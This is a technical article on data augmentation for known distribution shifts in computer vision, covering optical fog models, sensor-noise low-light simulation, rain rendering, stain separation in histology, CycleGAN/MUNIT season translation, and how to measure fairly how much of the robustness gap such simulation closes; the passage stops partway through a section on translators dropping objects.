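# Data augmentation for known distribution shifts: simulating weather, lighting and seasons in training data

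## Known distribution shifts and the argument for simulating them

Machine-learning models usually do worse on data that differs from the examples they were trained on. Developers can often predict the difference. For example, the developers of a self-driving car might train a model to assign every pixel of a camera image to a class such as road, car or person. They might have thousands of labelled photographs of streets in clear daylight, but know that the car will also drive in fog. They could photograph foggy streets and pay people to label the images, or they could add artificial fog to the photographs they already have and train the model on those.

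A known shift can greatly reduce a model's performance. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, collected 4,006 driving photographs taken in fog, darkness, rain and snow, and tested existing models on them. One network, HRNet, trained on the clear-weather dataset Cityscapes, scores 80.4 on that dataset but only 38.4 on the foggy ACDC photographs. These percentages are mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions for each class divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes. Fog may not account for all 42 points of the drop, since the ACDC photographs also show different streets through a different camera.

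Labelling photographs of real fog is slow work. The ACDC annotators spent an average of 3.3 hours on each image, and when they could not make out part of a scene, they consulted a clear photograph of the same place. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) note in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* that this labour hardly scales to every adverse condition and every combination of conditions, such as fog at night. Adding artificial fog to a clear photograph that is already labelled avoids most of this work, because nothing in the scene moves and the labels still apply.

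### Terms

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write it as an inequality between two joint distributions of inputs *x* and labels *y*:

$$P(x, y \mid \text{source}) \neq P(x, y \mid \text{target})$$

The source is the data available for training, and the target is the set of conditions the model must handle. Each is a domain, meaning a group of data that shares one origin or condition, such as one hospital, one camera or one kind of weather. In the fog case, the inputs change but the correct labels don't, because a car in fog is still a car. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the inequality also allows the relation between inputs and labels to change while the inputs look familiar. Changing the look of training images while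 keeping their labels does not address that kind of shift.

A known shift is one that developers can name and describe before deployment. The structurally novel events that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) warns about are mostly unknown shifts. The distinction is not sharp, since a team may expect fog without knowing how thick it will be or what other conditions will come with it.

AI safety researchers care about foreseeable shifts because a model can fail under them without any sign of trouble, although its developers had the chance to prepare; *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a speech recogniser that trained on clean recordings, does very badly on noisy ones and often stays highly confident. Fog has already raised the issue on public roads. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the US road-safety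 regulator is examining nine crashes, one of them fatal to a pedestrian, in which Tesla's camera-based driving software did not detect in time that glare, fog or dust had degraded its view. (That inquiry concerns missing warnings and not training data, so it is no evidence for or against simulation.)

Data augmentation means adding transformed copies of training examples, with labels carried over from the originals. Generic augmentation uses transformations chosen without a particular shift in mind, such as flipping or cropping an image. Condition-specific augmentation imitates a particular condition, such as fog. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) introduces a related term, targeted augmentation, for transformations that vary the misleading features that differ between domains and leave the useful ones alone, which simulated fog may or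 may not do.

Simulated data can also be partly or fully synthetic. A real photograph with artificial fog added is partly synthetic. If the street is computer-rendered too, the image is fully synthetic, which Hahner and colleagues call "purely synthetic". Rendering provides the exact distance to every surface, which makes the simulated fog better, but rendered streets may lack the richness of real ones.

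Simulating known shifts is easy to confuse with three related methods. Adversarial training searches for the small changes to an input that most increase the model's error, whether or not they are realistic. Domain adaptation trains on data from the target conditions, usually without labels, whereas simulation can start from only a description of those conditions. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model after deployment, using the inputs it receives.

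### The argument in five premises

Training on simulated fog replaces one quantity with another. The developers want a low average error on real foggy images, which they do not have. What they can minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{source},\; s\sim q}\big[\,\ell(f(T_s(x)),\,y)\,\big]$$

where *f* is the model, *T* is the transformation, *s* is its severity (here the density of the fog), *q* is the mix of severities that the developers have chosen, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A more classical remedy would be to reweight the source data. Liu and colleagues describe the method: each training example counts for more if it is more probable under the target than under the source. But if the source holds no foggy images at all, no set of weights will produce one, and something has to put them there.

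The case for letting the simulated error stand in for the real one rests on five premises:

1. The developers have identified the shift correctly.
2. The transformation reproduces the part of the shift that matters to the model.
3. The labels, and the information needed to predict them, survive the transformation.
4. The transformed data covers the range of conditions that the model will meet.
5. What the model learns from simulated examples carries over to real ones.

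If all five hold, training on the simulated data closes as much of the gap as the condition permits. Training cannot recover what the camera never recorded, such as objects hidden by fog.

Premise 1 can fail because a team misdiagnoses the shift. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada, then tested it with one thing changed at a time. Its error rate was 27.2% on photographs like the training ones, 28.6% on photographs from an older camera, and 56.7% on photographs from France. A team that had simulated only the older camera would have prepared for a shift that added 1.4 percentage points of error and missed one that added 29.5.

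Premise 2 typically fails when the simulation leaves out what makes the condition hard. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a filter that greys the whole image evenly misses much of the difficulty of detecting distant cars. However, the premise does not require realism. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a difference in distribution does not by itself establish failure, since its significance depends on which features changed and how robust the system is to them. Artificial fog might therefore be useful for training even if it looks wrong to a person, or look realistic and be of little use.

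Premise 3 breaks when the transformation destroys evidence. Thick artificial fog can erase a distant pedestrian while the inherited label still marks those pixels as a person, so the model is trained to predict a person from blank grey pixels. Randomising the background can also remove evidence, though less obviously. Gao and colleagues study automatic wildlife cameras, where the background varies from camera to camera but also indicates the habitat, which helps to identify a blurred animal.

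Premise 4 is most at risk at the edge of the simulated range, for example when developers simulate light fog by day and the car drives into dense fog at night.

Premise 5 resembles premise 2, but it concerns what the model learns rather than what the transformation leaves out. If the fog filter leaves a faint halo around every car, for example, a model that relies on the halo to find cars will do well in simulated fog and badly on a real road.

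Researchers disagree about how often premise 5 fails. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to synthetic changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues replied with a set of real blurry photographs, on which performance tracked performance under simulated blur. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the natural shifts in the earlier study were newly collected datasets that no blur or fog filter was designed to imitate. The earlier result therefore bears on premise 1 at least as much as on premise 5.

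If a premise holds only partly, simulating the shift will usually still give part of the gain. A gain does not prove that the premises hold, since a model might improve in fog simply because it trained for longer.

### Measuring how much of the gap closes

The robustness gap is the drop in performance from source data to target conditions. For example, if a hypothetical model labels 80% of pixels correctly in clear weather and 60% in fog, the gap is 20 points. The share of the gap closed is the gain under target conditions divided by the original gap to a stated reference. If training on simulated fog raises the model's accuracy in fog to 70%, it closes half the gap (10/20), with clear-weather accuracy as the reference.

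However, a network may not be able to match its clear-weather performance in fog. Suppose the same network, trained on real foggy images, gets 72%. Against that reference, the possible gain was only 12 points, and simulation achieved 10 of them, or 83%. The model and the gain are the same in both calculations, so the share is hard to interpret unless the reference is stated.

A model trained on real fog can still be outperformed in fog. In the ACDC experiments, HRNet scored 70.8 in fog after training on the dataset's 400 foggy images, and 74.7 after training on night, rain and snow as well. The share of the gap closed is also unreliable when the gap is small. If the reference in the invented example were 62% instead of 72%, a one-point gain would count as half the gap, but a small test set cannot reliably detect a one-point gain.

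A smaller drop in accuracy between ordinary and shifted images doesn't always mean that a model handles the shift better. In a table from Hendrycks and colleagues, a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs and 63.9% of artistic renditions of the same kinds of object, a gap of 56.0 points. An adversarially trained network had a gap of 43.5 points, but it was worse on both test sets, with error rates of 25.1% and 68.6%. Its gap was smaller because it lost more accuracy on the photographs than on the renditions.

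General accuracy muddies the comparison from the other side, because better models tend to do better everywhere. Taori and colleagues imagine one model with 80% accuracy on a standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and another with 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate under the shift, yet they would call the first more robust, because it loses 5 points where the other loses 14. Their measure, effective robustness, subtracts what ordinary accuracy already predicts:

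$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is a curve fitted to models without any special robustness training. Since ρ can rise while both accuracies fall, they also report relative robustness, which is the change in acc₂ that an intervention produces. They want both ρ and relative robustness to be positive.

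In the fog example, suppose the augmented model's accuracy rose from 80% to 84% in clear weather as well as from 60% to 70% in fog, and that ordinary models with 84% in clear weather get 65% in fog. Then 5 of the 10 points gained in fog came with better general accuracy, and the other 5 are effective robustness. Someone who only wants the car to work in fog may not care about the split, but it matters a good deal to anyone asking whether the simulated fog caused the improvement.

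### What a fair test needs

Fitting β takes many models (Taori and colleagues used 78), so a study of two or three networks has to rely on careful comparison instead.

The test images must be real. A test on simulated fog can show whether a model copes with other densities of the same artificial fog, but it relies on premise 5 and so can't test it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* suggests simulated data for benchmarks of rare and extreme events, which is reasonable where real examples barely exist, but fog is not that rare. The real images should also come from places absent from the training data, so that a model can't raise its score by remembering a street. ACDC ensures this by splitting its training, validation and test images geographically. Its creators also withhold the labels of the test set, which includes 500 foggy photographs. Earlier fog studies had less real test data. In *Semantic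 Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) tested on 101 real images, only 33 of them with fine labels, so differences of a point or two should be treated with caution.

The comparison also needs a control network trained on the same photographs without the fog, for the same number of steps at the same settings. The 2017 study lacks one. Its main experiment took a network that had learned from 2,975 clear photographs, trained it for 3,000 more steps on 498 photographs with artificial fog, and compared it with the original, which got no further training. The extra steps could explain part of the improvement. Crop size could also have contributed. The original network had trained on large crops of each image, but memory limits forced the researchers to test on smaller ones, and only the fog-trained version had trained on crops of about that size. Sakaridis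 and colleagues did hold training constant when they compared their fog with cruder versions, and the more careful fog did better on real images. The quality of the fog evidently mattered, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the total gain came from fog. A further control with generic augmentation would show whether fog in particular helps or whether any added variety would do.

Finally, researchers should not use the test set to choose the model. They save many versions of a network during training and try many settings, and picking whichever scores best on the test images makes luck look like improvement. Hahner and colleagues avoided this for their saved versions by keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out simulated images. But they also tried several fog densities and reported the ones that worked best on real fog, which raises the same problem unless they used separate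 real images to choose them. A developer with no real foggy images would have had to choose a density without testing it on real fog.

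## Simulating conditions with image filters and optical models

A developer with no foggy photographs needs to alter clear ones so that they affect the model as foggy ones would. For some conditions, most of this transformation can come from physical equations, which describe how fog, dim light or tissue dye changes the light that reaches a sensor. A program can apply these equations pixel by pixel, and the developer can set the severity as a physical quantity, such as visibility in metres. This approach is weakest on premise 2, because an equation reproduces only the effects that somebody wrote into it.

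### Fog

Fog changes the light from an object in two ways. Its droplets scatter part of that light away from the camera, and they scatter daylight from all around towards the camera. Over a short stretch of path *ds*, a beam of brightness *I* loses β*I ds* and gains β*L ds*, where *L* is the brightness of the fog itself and β is the fraction of light that the fog scatters per metre:

$$\frac{dI}{ds} = -\beta I + \beta L$$

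If the beam leaves the object with brightness *R* and travels a distance *d* to the camera, the solution is

$$I = R\,t + L(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Sakaridis and colleagues used this formula to make Foggy Cityscapes, the artificially foggy version of Cityscapes that they trained on. The formula is applied to each colour channel of every pixel. *R* is the pixel's value in the clear photograph and *I* is its value in fog. The transmission *t* is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera. *L* is usually called the atmospheric light and β the attenuation coefficient. As *d* grows, *t* approaches zero and every object takes on the colour of the fog.

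By convention, visibility is the distance at which *t* falls to 0.05. Since e^(−2.996) is 0.05, visibility equals 2.996/β. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km, so β in fog is at least about 0.003 per metre.

Take β = 0.02 per metre, which gives a visibility of 150 m. At 50 m, *t* = e^(−1) = 0.37. Suppose the fog has brightness 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the camera is looking at a dark surface of brightness 0.2 beside a lighter one of 0.6. The dark surface becomes 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.63 = 0.64, and the lighter one becomes 0.79. Both are brighter than before, and the difference between them has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.15. The same two surfaces at other distances come out as follows:

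| Distance | Transmission *t* | Dark surface (0.2) | Lighter surface (0.6) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 150 m | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

A uniform grey overlay applies one value of *t* to the whole image. At half strength it would cut the difference between the surfaces to 0.20 at every distance, so a car at 10 m would look too foggy and a car at 150 m would stand out far too clearly. A network could learn to handle such images by doubling the contrast everywhere, which does not work in real fog.

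The formula therefore needs a distance for every pixel, and most photographs come without one. *FogGuard* (Gharatappeh, Neshatfar and colleagues, 2024) describes a shortcut from an earlier system, IA-YOLO, which assumes that depth is greatest at the centre of the image and decreases towards the edges. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, the assumed depth is about 25 units in the middle and 9 in the corners. This is roughly right for a photograph taken straight down a road, but in a close-up of a parked car it puts the thickest fog on the car. *FogGuard* instead estimates depth with MiDaS, a neural network that needs only a single image. However, MiDaS estimates relative depth, so the β values sampled in *FogGuard* (from 0 to 0.15) do not convert into a visibility in metres.

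### The Foggy Cityscapes procedure

Cityscapes has better depth information than most datasets because its cameras took photographs in stereo pairs. Sakaridis and colleagues turn each pair into fog in five steps:

1. They compute a raw depth map from the disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right images. Near points shift more.
2. They repair the map, which has large holes and errors. They discard the depth of any pixel whose colour differs too much from its supposed match in the other image. They then divide the photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fit a flat plane to each patch that has enough valid depths. A patch with too few borrows the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour.
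3. They convert depth, which runs along the camera's axis, into distance along the line of sight. At the edge of a wide image the two differ noticeably.
4. They compute *t* from the distance and the chosen β.
5. They smooth *t* with a guided filter, which evens out the values within an object but keeps sharp edges wherever the clear photograph has them.

The last step matters because an error in *t* at the outline of a car leaves a rim of incorrect fog around it, like the halo in the example for premise 5. Without the smoothing, the trained network scored 36.8 mIoU on real fog instead of 37.8, which is a small difference for such a small test set.

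The atmospheric light *L* also comes from the photograph. The program selects a pixel to represent the sky, but sometimes picks a white wall or another bright object, which gives the fog the wrong colour. Sunny photographs keep their hard shadows and strong contrast under the artificial fog, so the result doesn't look much like a foggy day. The researchers therefore kept only photographs with an overcast sky and a correctly chosen sky pixel, about one in six of the finely labelled training images. They made five versions of these images, with β from 0.005 to 0.06 and visibility from about 600 m down to 50 m.

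### Other effects that depend on scene geometry

Distance matters in conditions other than fog. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues built a set of 20 image corruptions, most of which account for the shape of the scene. They contrast it with Common Corruptions, an older, widely used set that alters the whole image evenly.

Motion blur from a moving camera depends on how far away each object is. Suppose a camera pointing out of the side of a car moves 10 cm while the shutter is open, and its focal length is 1,000 pixels. An object 2 m away smears across 50 pixels, and one 20 m away smears across 5. An ordinary blur filter smears both by the same amount. To account for distance, Kar and colleagues turn the photograph into a cloud of points in space, move a virtual camera along a path, fill in the parts that the original camera couldn't see, and combine the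 views. For defocus, they slice the scene into layers by depth, choose one to keep sharp, and blur the others according to their distance from it.

Some effects, such as adding a lamp that casts shadows or moving the viewpoint until a plant hides part of a fridge, need a full 3D model of the surfaces rather than depth alone, and few datasets have one. The depth-based effects work on ordinary photographs, with depth estimated by MiDaS, and are fast enough to compute during training. Depth-aware defocus took 0.87 seconds for a batch of 128 small images, compared with 0.54 seconds for the version that ignores depth.

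### Low light

Simulating darkness by multiplying every pixel of a daylight photograph by a small number removes more light than intended, because stored pixel values are not proportional to light. The camera applies a curve that brightens the dark parts to suit human vision. In its simplest form, the gamma curve, the stored value is the amount of light raised to the power 1/γ. With γ = 2, a tenth of the light gives a stored value of √0.1, or 32% of the original. Multiplying the stored pixels by 0.1 therefore simulates a hundredth of the light.

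The more serious fault is that the darkened image has too little noise. Photons arrive at random, so the number a sensor element collects varies by about √*N* around its average, *N*. This variation, called shot noise, is about 3% of the signal at 1,000 photons, 10% at 100 and 32% at 10. The sensor's electronics add read noise, which doesn't shrink as the light fades. Both make real night photographs grainy. Multiplying a daylight photograph by 0.1 shrinks its noise and signal equally, so a network can nearly undo the darkening by multiplying by 10.

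Cui, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection*, add the darkness at the point where it arises, in the sensor. They first work backwards from the stored photograph: they invert the tone curve and the gamma curve, then the colour conversion and the white balance, until the pixel values are proportional to light again. They multiply these values by a factor *k*, which is 0.1 on average and varies between 0.01 and 1, and add noise. For a pixel with true intensity *x*, the dimmed signal is *kx* and the variance of the noise is

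$$\sigma^2 = \delta_r^2 + \delta_s\,k x$$

where δ_r sets the read noise and δ_s the shot noise. They then add the small rounding error of the camera's analogue-to-digital converter and process the image forwards again. The gamma curve now stretches the dark end of the scale, noise included, much as it would in a real camera. (The steps that they list for the way back leave out the tone curve, so the reconstruction is not quite symmetrical.)

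Converting the image to sensor values first makes the noise easy to describe. *Towards Low Light Enhancement with RAW Images* (2021) explains that a two-term formula of this kind fits the raw signal, whereas the camera's later processing distorts the noise in ways that are hard to write down. Cui and colleagues say that simpler methods, such as inverting the gamma curve and adding ordinary Gaussian noise, generalise poorly to real dark images.

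Nobody can invert a camera's processing exactly from the photograph alone. The chips that do the processing are typically proprietary black boxes, according to *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025). Cui and colleagues therefore vary what they don't know, drawing γ at random between 2 and 3.5, varying the white balance, and mixing colour conversions from four camera models. They skip the step that reconstructs full colour from the sensor's mosaic of red, green and blue elements, on the grounds that images from the internet come from too many sources to follow one procedure.

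Their *k* is the same across the whole image, but real darkness is seldom uniform. *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026) also works through sensor values, but it multiplies the image by a map of uneven illumination to imitate the shade under a bridge deck. This helps with shade, but it does not turn a street at noon into a street at night, because the sun's shadows are still on the road and the street lamps are still off. A common alternative is to translate day into night with a generative model.

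### Rain

Rain is a collection of effects, and simulations differ in which of them they include. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, concentrate on the falling water. Almost all the drops in view are too far away to cover even one pixel. In rain of 50 mm an hour, only 1.24% of them do, by the researchers' calculation for one car-mounted camera. The rest act together as a thin fog, for which they use nearly the same formula as before, with

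$$t = e^{-0.312\,R^{0.67}\,d}$$

Here *R* is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and *d* is in kilometres. At 100 mm an hour this veil has the same effect as fog with a visibility of about 440 m, so even a violent downpour obscures distant objects less than moderately dense fog does.

The program draws the larger drops, those wider than 1 mm, one at a time. A particle simulator gives each drop's position and path, taking into account the car's speed, which changes the slant of the streaks. The program picks the best-fitting streak from a database of 20 (each with ten patterns of wobble) and stretches it to match the path. To set the streak's brightness, the program estimates the drop's surroundings from the photograph, because a falling drop acts as a wide-angle lens that covers 165 degrees, more than the camera sees. The drop's brightness is 94% of the average within its field of view plus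 6% of the average over the whole surroundings. Finally, the program blurs the drops that are out of focus, blends the drops into the image, and restores the image's average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

Tremblay and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out wet surfaces, reflections and clouds. When they asked 67 people how realistic rain images looked, real photographs averaged 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, the physical simulation 0.44, and earlier methods between 0.08 and 0.30. A generative network scored 0.68 because it made the scene look wet, even though it conveyed hardly any falling rain. In the real rainy photographs that the researchers took from nuScenes, a large driving dataset, the sky is dark and out-of-focus drops sit on the lens, but no falling rain is visible. For a camera like that one, the streaks may be the least relevant part of the simulation,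 although they take the most work to produce.

Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024), in *A-BDD*, cover more of these effects by treating them as separate building blocks. They applied seven combinations, at five intensities each, to 1,820 daytime driving photographs from the dataset BDD100K. The blocks relevant to rain are:

- **Overcast sky:** the program drains colour from the image and uses the segmentation labels to find the sky and turn it grey.
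- **Streaks:** a particle system draws falling rain, always together with the overcast effect.
- **Wet road:** a depth map shows which part of the scene each point of the road would reflect, and a setting controls how rough or shiny the surface is.
- **Puddles:** random noise patterns give them irregular outlines, and the program projects these onto the road.
- **Lens droplets:** semi-transparent drops sit on the lens or windscreen.

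One of the seven combinations simulates rain with streaks, wet road, lens droplets, overcast sky and fog. The researchers set the proportions by eye. A classifier they trained on real photographs to recognise rain, fog, snow and sun classified the stronger versions of this mixture as fog more than 91% of the time, so a developer who trains on those versions may be preparing the model mostly for fog. The overcast effect carries another risk because it uses the labels to edit the image. The grey begins exactly where the "sky" label begins, so a network might learn to find the sky by the edge of the edit, which would violate premise 5.

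### Tissue stain

In medical imaging, differences between laboratories often cause distribution shift, as weather does in outdoor images. Pathologists usually colour tissue slices with the dyes haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Laboratories differ in how strongly they apply each dye, so a model trained on one laboratory's slides may do worse on another's.

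Shifting the colours of the whole image would be the equivalent of the grey overlay. A better method starts from the same exponential law as the fog formula, without the scattered daylight. Light of intensity *I*₀ enters the slide and *I* comes out, and each extra unit of dye removes the same fraction of what is left. If a given amount of dye lets half the light through, twice the amount lets a quarter through and three times an eighth. *Multi-target stain normalization for histology slides* (2024) sets out the usual remedy, which is to convert brightness to optical density:

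$$OD = -\log\left(\frac{I}{I_0}\right)$$

Optical density is proportional to the amount of dye, and the densities of two dyes in the same spot simply add up. Each pixel then has three densities, one each for red, green and blue, and these are a sum of the two dyes' characteristic colours:

$$OD = i_H\,\mathbf{s}_H + i_E\,\mathbf{s}_E$$

The vectors **s** describe how strongly each dye absorbs red, green and blue light, and the program solves for the amounts *i*. The vectors can come from slides stained with a single dye, as in *Whole-Slide Mitosis Detection in H&E Breast Histology Using PHH3 as a Reference* (2018), or the program can estimate them from the image by finding the plane in which most of its densities lie. The program then changes each amount separately, adds the dyes back together and converts the result to brightness.

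As an invented example, suppose haematoxylin absorbs (0.6, 0.7, 0.3) per unit in red, green and blue, and eosin absorbs (0.1, 1.0, 0.1). A pixel with one unit of haematoxylin and half a unit of eosin has densities of (0.65, 1.2, 0.35). With 20% more eosin, they become (0.66, 1.3, 0.36). With natural logarithms, the green brightness falls by about 10% and the other two by 1%, so the pixel turns pinker. A nucleus with almost no eosin would hardly change, whereas a colour shift of the whole image would alter it too.

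*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models* (2026) uses this separation to test models under controlled conditions, setting each dye to a chosen strength and removing nearly all the colour that neither dye accounts for. *SRA* (2024) draws the strengths at random for training and sometimes sets one dye to zero. It is for self-supervised learning, which uses no labels. On labelled slides, removing all the haematoxylin could hide the nuclei on which a diagnosis depends while the label stays the same, so premise 3 would fail.

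### What the filters leave out

Like naive darkening, the fog formula wrongly reduces noise as much as contrast, because it multiplies the clear photograph by *t*. In a real camera, noise enters after the fog has reduced the contrast. At 150 m in the earlier example, the two surfaces differ by only 0.02, and sensor noise could hide that difference in a real photograph. In the simulated photograph, the difference is almost as easy to distinguish from noise as it was before the fog was added, so a network can learn to recover details that a real camera would have lost.

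In *SynFog*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024) criticize the formula's handling of sensor noise and its neglect of indirect light, such as light that bounces off the road and buildings into the fog. They also object that a single value of *L* can't describe street lamps or headlights, which light up the fog around them at night, so the brightest fog may be close to the car. They instead render the whole scene by computer, without real photographs, tracing light from every source through the fog and then through a model of a phone camera.

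To test the method, Xie and colleagues photographed a colour chart in a 1.5 m glass box while fog cleared from it, measured the fog's density with a laser, and simulated the same views. The colours in their simulation followed the real ones as the fog's density changed, unlike those from the standard formula. However, they lined the box with black cloth and lit it with light bars at the sides to imitate night. The standard formula should do worst in that setting, so the experiment shows little about fog by day.

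In one study, researchers trained networks to remove fog from images, ran an object detector on the cleaned-up photographs of real roads, and measured mean average precision (a detection score out of 100). With one network, adding sensor noise to the training images raised the score from 69.5 to 71.5 on one set of real foggy photographs and from 54.7 to 55.5 on another. With a second network, they compared fog simulated by fully tracing the light with the standard formula applied to the same rendered scenes. Tracing scored 69.7 against the formula's 59.7 on the first set, but both scored 55.3 on the second. Noise seems worth adding, since it takes almost no extra computation. Accurate light transport takes much more, and whether it is worthwhile evidently depends on the photographs. These scores concern fog removal, so they may not apply to a detector trained directly on foggy images.

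Other omissions are easier to see. The formula is usually applied with one β for the whole image, but the density of real fog varies across a scene. Sakaridis and colleagues accept this and argue that uniform fog is a good enough substitute if the distances are accurate. Assion and colleagues point out that Foggy Cityscapes also lacks halos around lights, blur that increases with distance, and an overcast sky. Their own simulated fog adds the blur and the sky, but their methods work only for daytime images.

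A developer could add most of these effects with a longer formula, but simulating a change of season takes more than that. Snow on the ground hides kerbs and lane markings, rounds off the shapes of parked cars and changes where people walk. A filter can draw falling flakes, but adding snow on the ground would require working out where it settles and what it covers, and would make some of the labels wrong. Bare trees in winter expose the buildings behind them. Filtering a summer photograph can't recover a wall that the leaves were hiding, so the missing content has to be invented.

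### A recent dataset

For *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision under adverse conditions*, Duong, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made 11 altered versions of each of 3,109 construction-site photographs, or 34,199 images in total. They added fog with the formula used in Foggy Cityscapes, taking depth from Depth Anything V2, a network that estimates it from a single image. For rain and snow, a generative model first edited the scene according to a written prompt that asked for a grey sky or snow on the ground, and a particle program then drew streaks or flakes in three layers, from far to near. A generative model alone produced the night images.

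Their fog is mild. The version they call heavy has a visibility of 300 to 500 m, which leaves 61% to 74% of an object's light at 50 m, compared with 37% in the example above. Labels like "heavy" are a poor guide to severity because definitions vary. Xie and colleagues, who follow a Chinese national standard, count even 600 m as heavy fog. Visibility in metres is safer to compare, provided the estimated depths have the right scale.

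To protect the labels, Duong and colleagues used the features of a vision network to compare each altered image with its original, and kept a scene only if eight of its versions were all similar enough. A slightly looser threshold would have kept almost twice as many scenes. The check makes it less likely that the remaining images are missing a worker or an excavator that the generative model erased. It probably also favours scenes in which the weather changed little, so the dataset may have too few of the difficult images that developers most need.

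The researchers measured how close each group of images came to real photographs of the same weather, but did not report training a detector on the images. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of image features and is lower for more similar groups. Images at all three fog levels were closer than the unaltered photographs to each of three real collections, though for heavy fog the distance to ACDC's foggy images fell only from 220.1 to 217.1. Light rain reduced the distance to ACDC's rainy images from 199.3 to 192.2. For heavy rain, the researchers added a denser layer of streaks and haze to the light-rain images without running the generative model again. The distance rose to 237.6, so these images were further from real rain than the dry photographs were.

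## Simulating conditions with generative models and rendered scenes

Turning summer into winter, or day into night, requires information about the objects in a photograph. Only some trees lose their leaves in winter, and at night windows and headlights light up but walls don't. The fog formula uses only colour and distance, so it treats a street lamp and a white wall alike.

A developer can train a network on separate collections of summer and winter photographs, edit each photograph with an existing diffusion model, or build and render an entire virtual street. The choice determines how much the developer can control and whether the labels still describe the image.

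### Translation between unpaired collections

The ideal training data would be pairs of photographs of the same street in both seasons, with the same cars and people in the same places, but nobody can collect such pairs in ordinary traffic. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, introduced CycleGAN, which needs only two unmatched collections of images. To change the season, they used 1,273 summer and 854 winter photographs of Yosemite from Flickr, with no labels.

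CycleGAN trains four networks together. A generator *G* turns summer photographs into winter ones, and another, *F*, turns winter into summer. Each season also has a discriminator, a network that classifies images as real or generated. Training repeats these steps:

1. *G* converts a summer photograph *a* into a winter image.
2. The winter discriminator, *D*_B, compares the image with real winter photographs, judging one patch of 70 by 70 pixels at a time. Training adjusts *G* to make the two harder to distinguish.
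3. *F* converts the winter image back to summer, and the program measures how far the result differs from *a*.
4. The program does the same in the other direction, starting from a winter photograph *b*.

The adversarial loss for step 2 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_B) = \mathbb{E}_b[\log D_B(b)] + \mathbb{E}_a[\log(1 - D_B(G(a)))]$$

where *D*_B gives the estimated probability that an image is a real winter photograph. Training adjusts *D*_B to raise this quantity and *G* to lower it. The return trip in step 3 is necessary because *G* could otherwise produce convincing winter scenes that had nothing to do with the input. It adds the cycle-consistency loss:

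$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_a\|F(G(a)) - a\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_b\|G(F(b)) - b\|_1$$

The full objective is the sum of the adversarial losses for both seasons and ten times this loss. After training, the developer runs *G* on the labelled summer photographs and gives each output the labels of its original.

CycleGAN gives a single winter version of each photograph, with no setting for the amount of snow. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*, designed MUNIT to produce many versions. MUNIT splits an image into a content code, which holds the spatial layout, and a style code, which holds the way that one season renders it. To make a winter image, the program combines the content of a summer photograph with a random winter style *s*:

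$$a_{\text{winter}} = G_B\big(E^{c}_A(a),\, s\big), \qquad s \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here *E*ᶜ_A extracts the content and *G*_B is the winter decoder. The losses train the networks to rebuild an image from its own codes and to recover both codes from a generated image. Changing the style changes the amount of snow on the same summer street. The style can also come from a particular winter photograph or from a search for the styles on which a model performs worst.

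The style code takes the place of severity in the training objective, but its numbers have no physical unit. It also sets the average and spread of each feature the decoder computes across the whole image, so a developer can choose a snowier style but not which pavement the snow lies on.

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), which uses MUNIT in robust training, explicitly assumes that the content code contains the information that determines the labels. However, MUNIT trains without labels, so its losses don't test this assumption.

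### How a translator adds and removes objects

The discriminators compare collections of images, which may differ in more than the season. Suppose that 40% of the summer photographs contain a pedestrian but only 10% of the winter ones do, because fewer people walk in the cold. If *G* keeps every pedestrian, its images are easy to distinguish from real winter photographs, so erasing three-quarters of the pedestrians would lower the adversarial loss.

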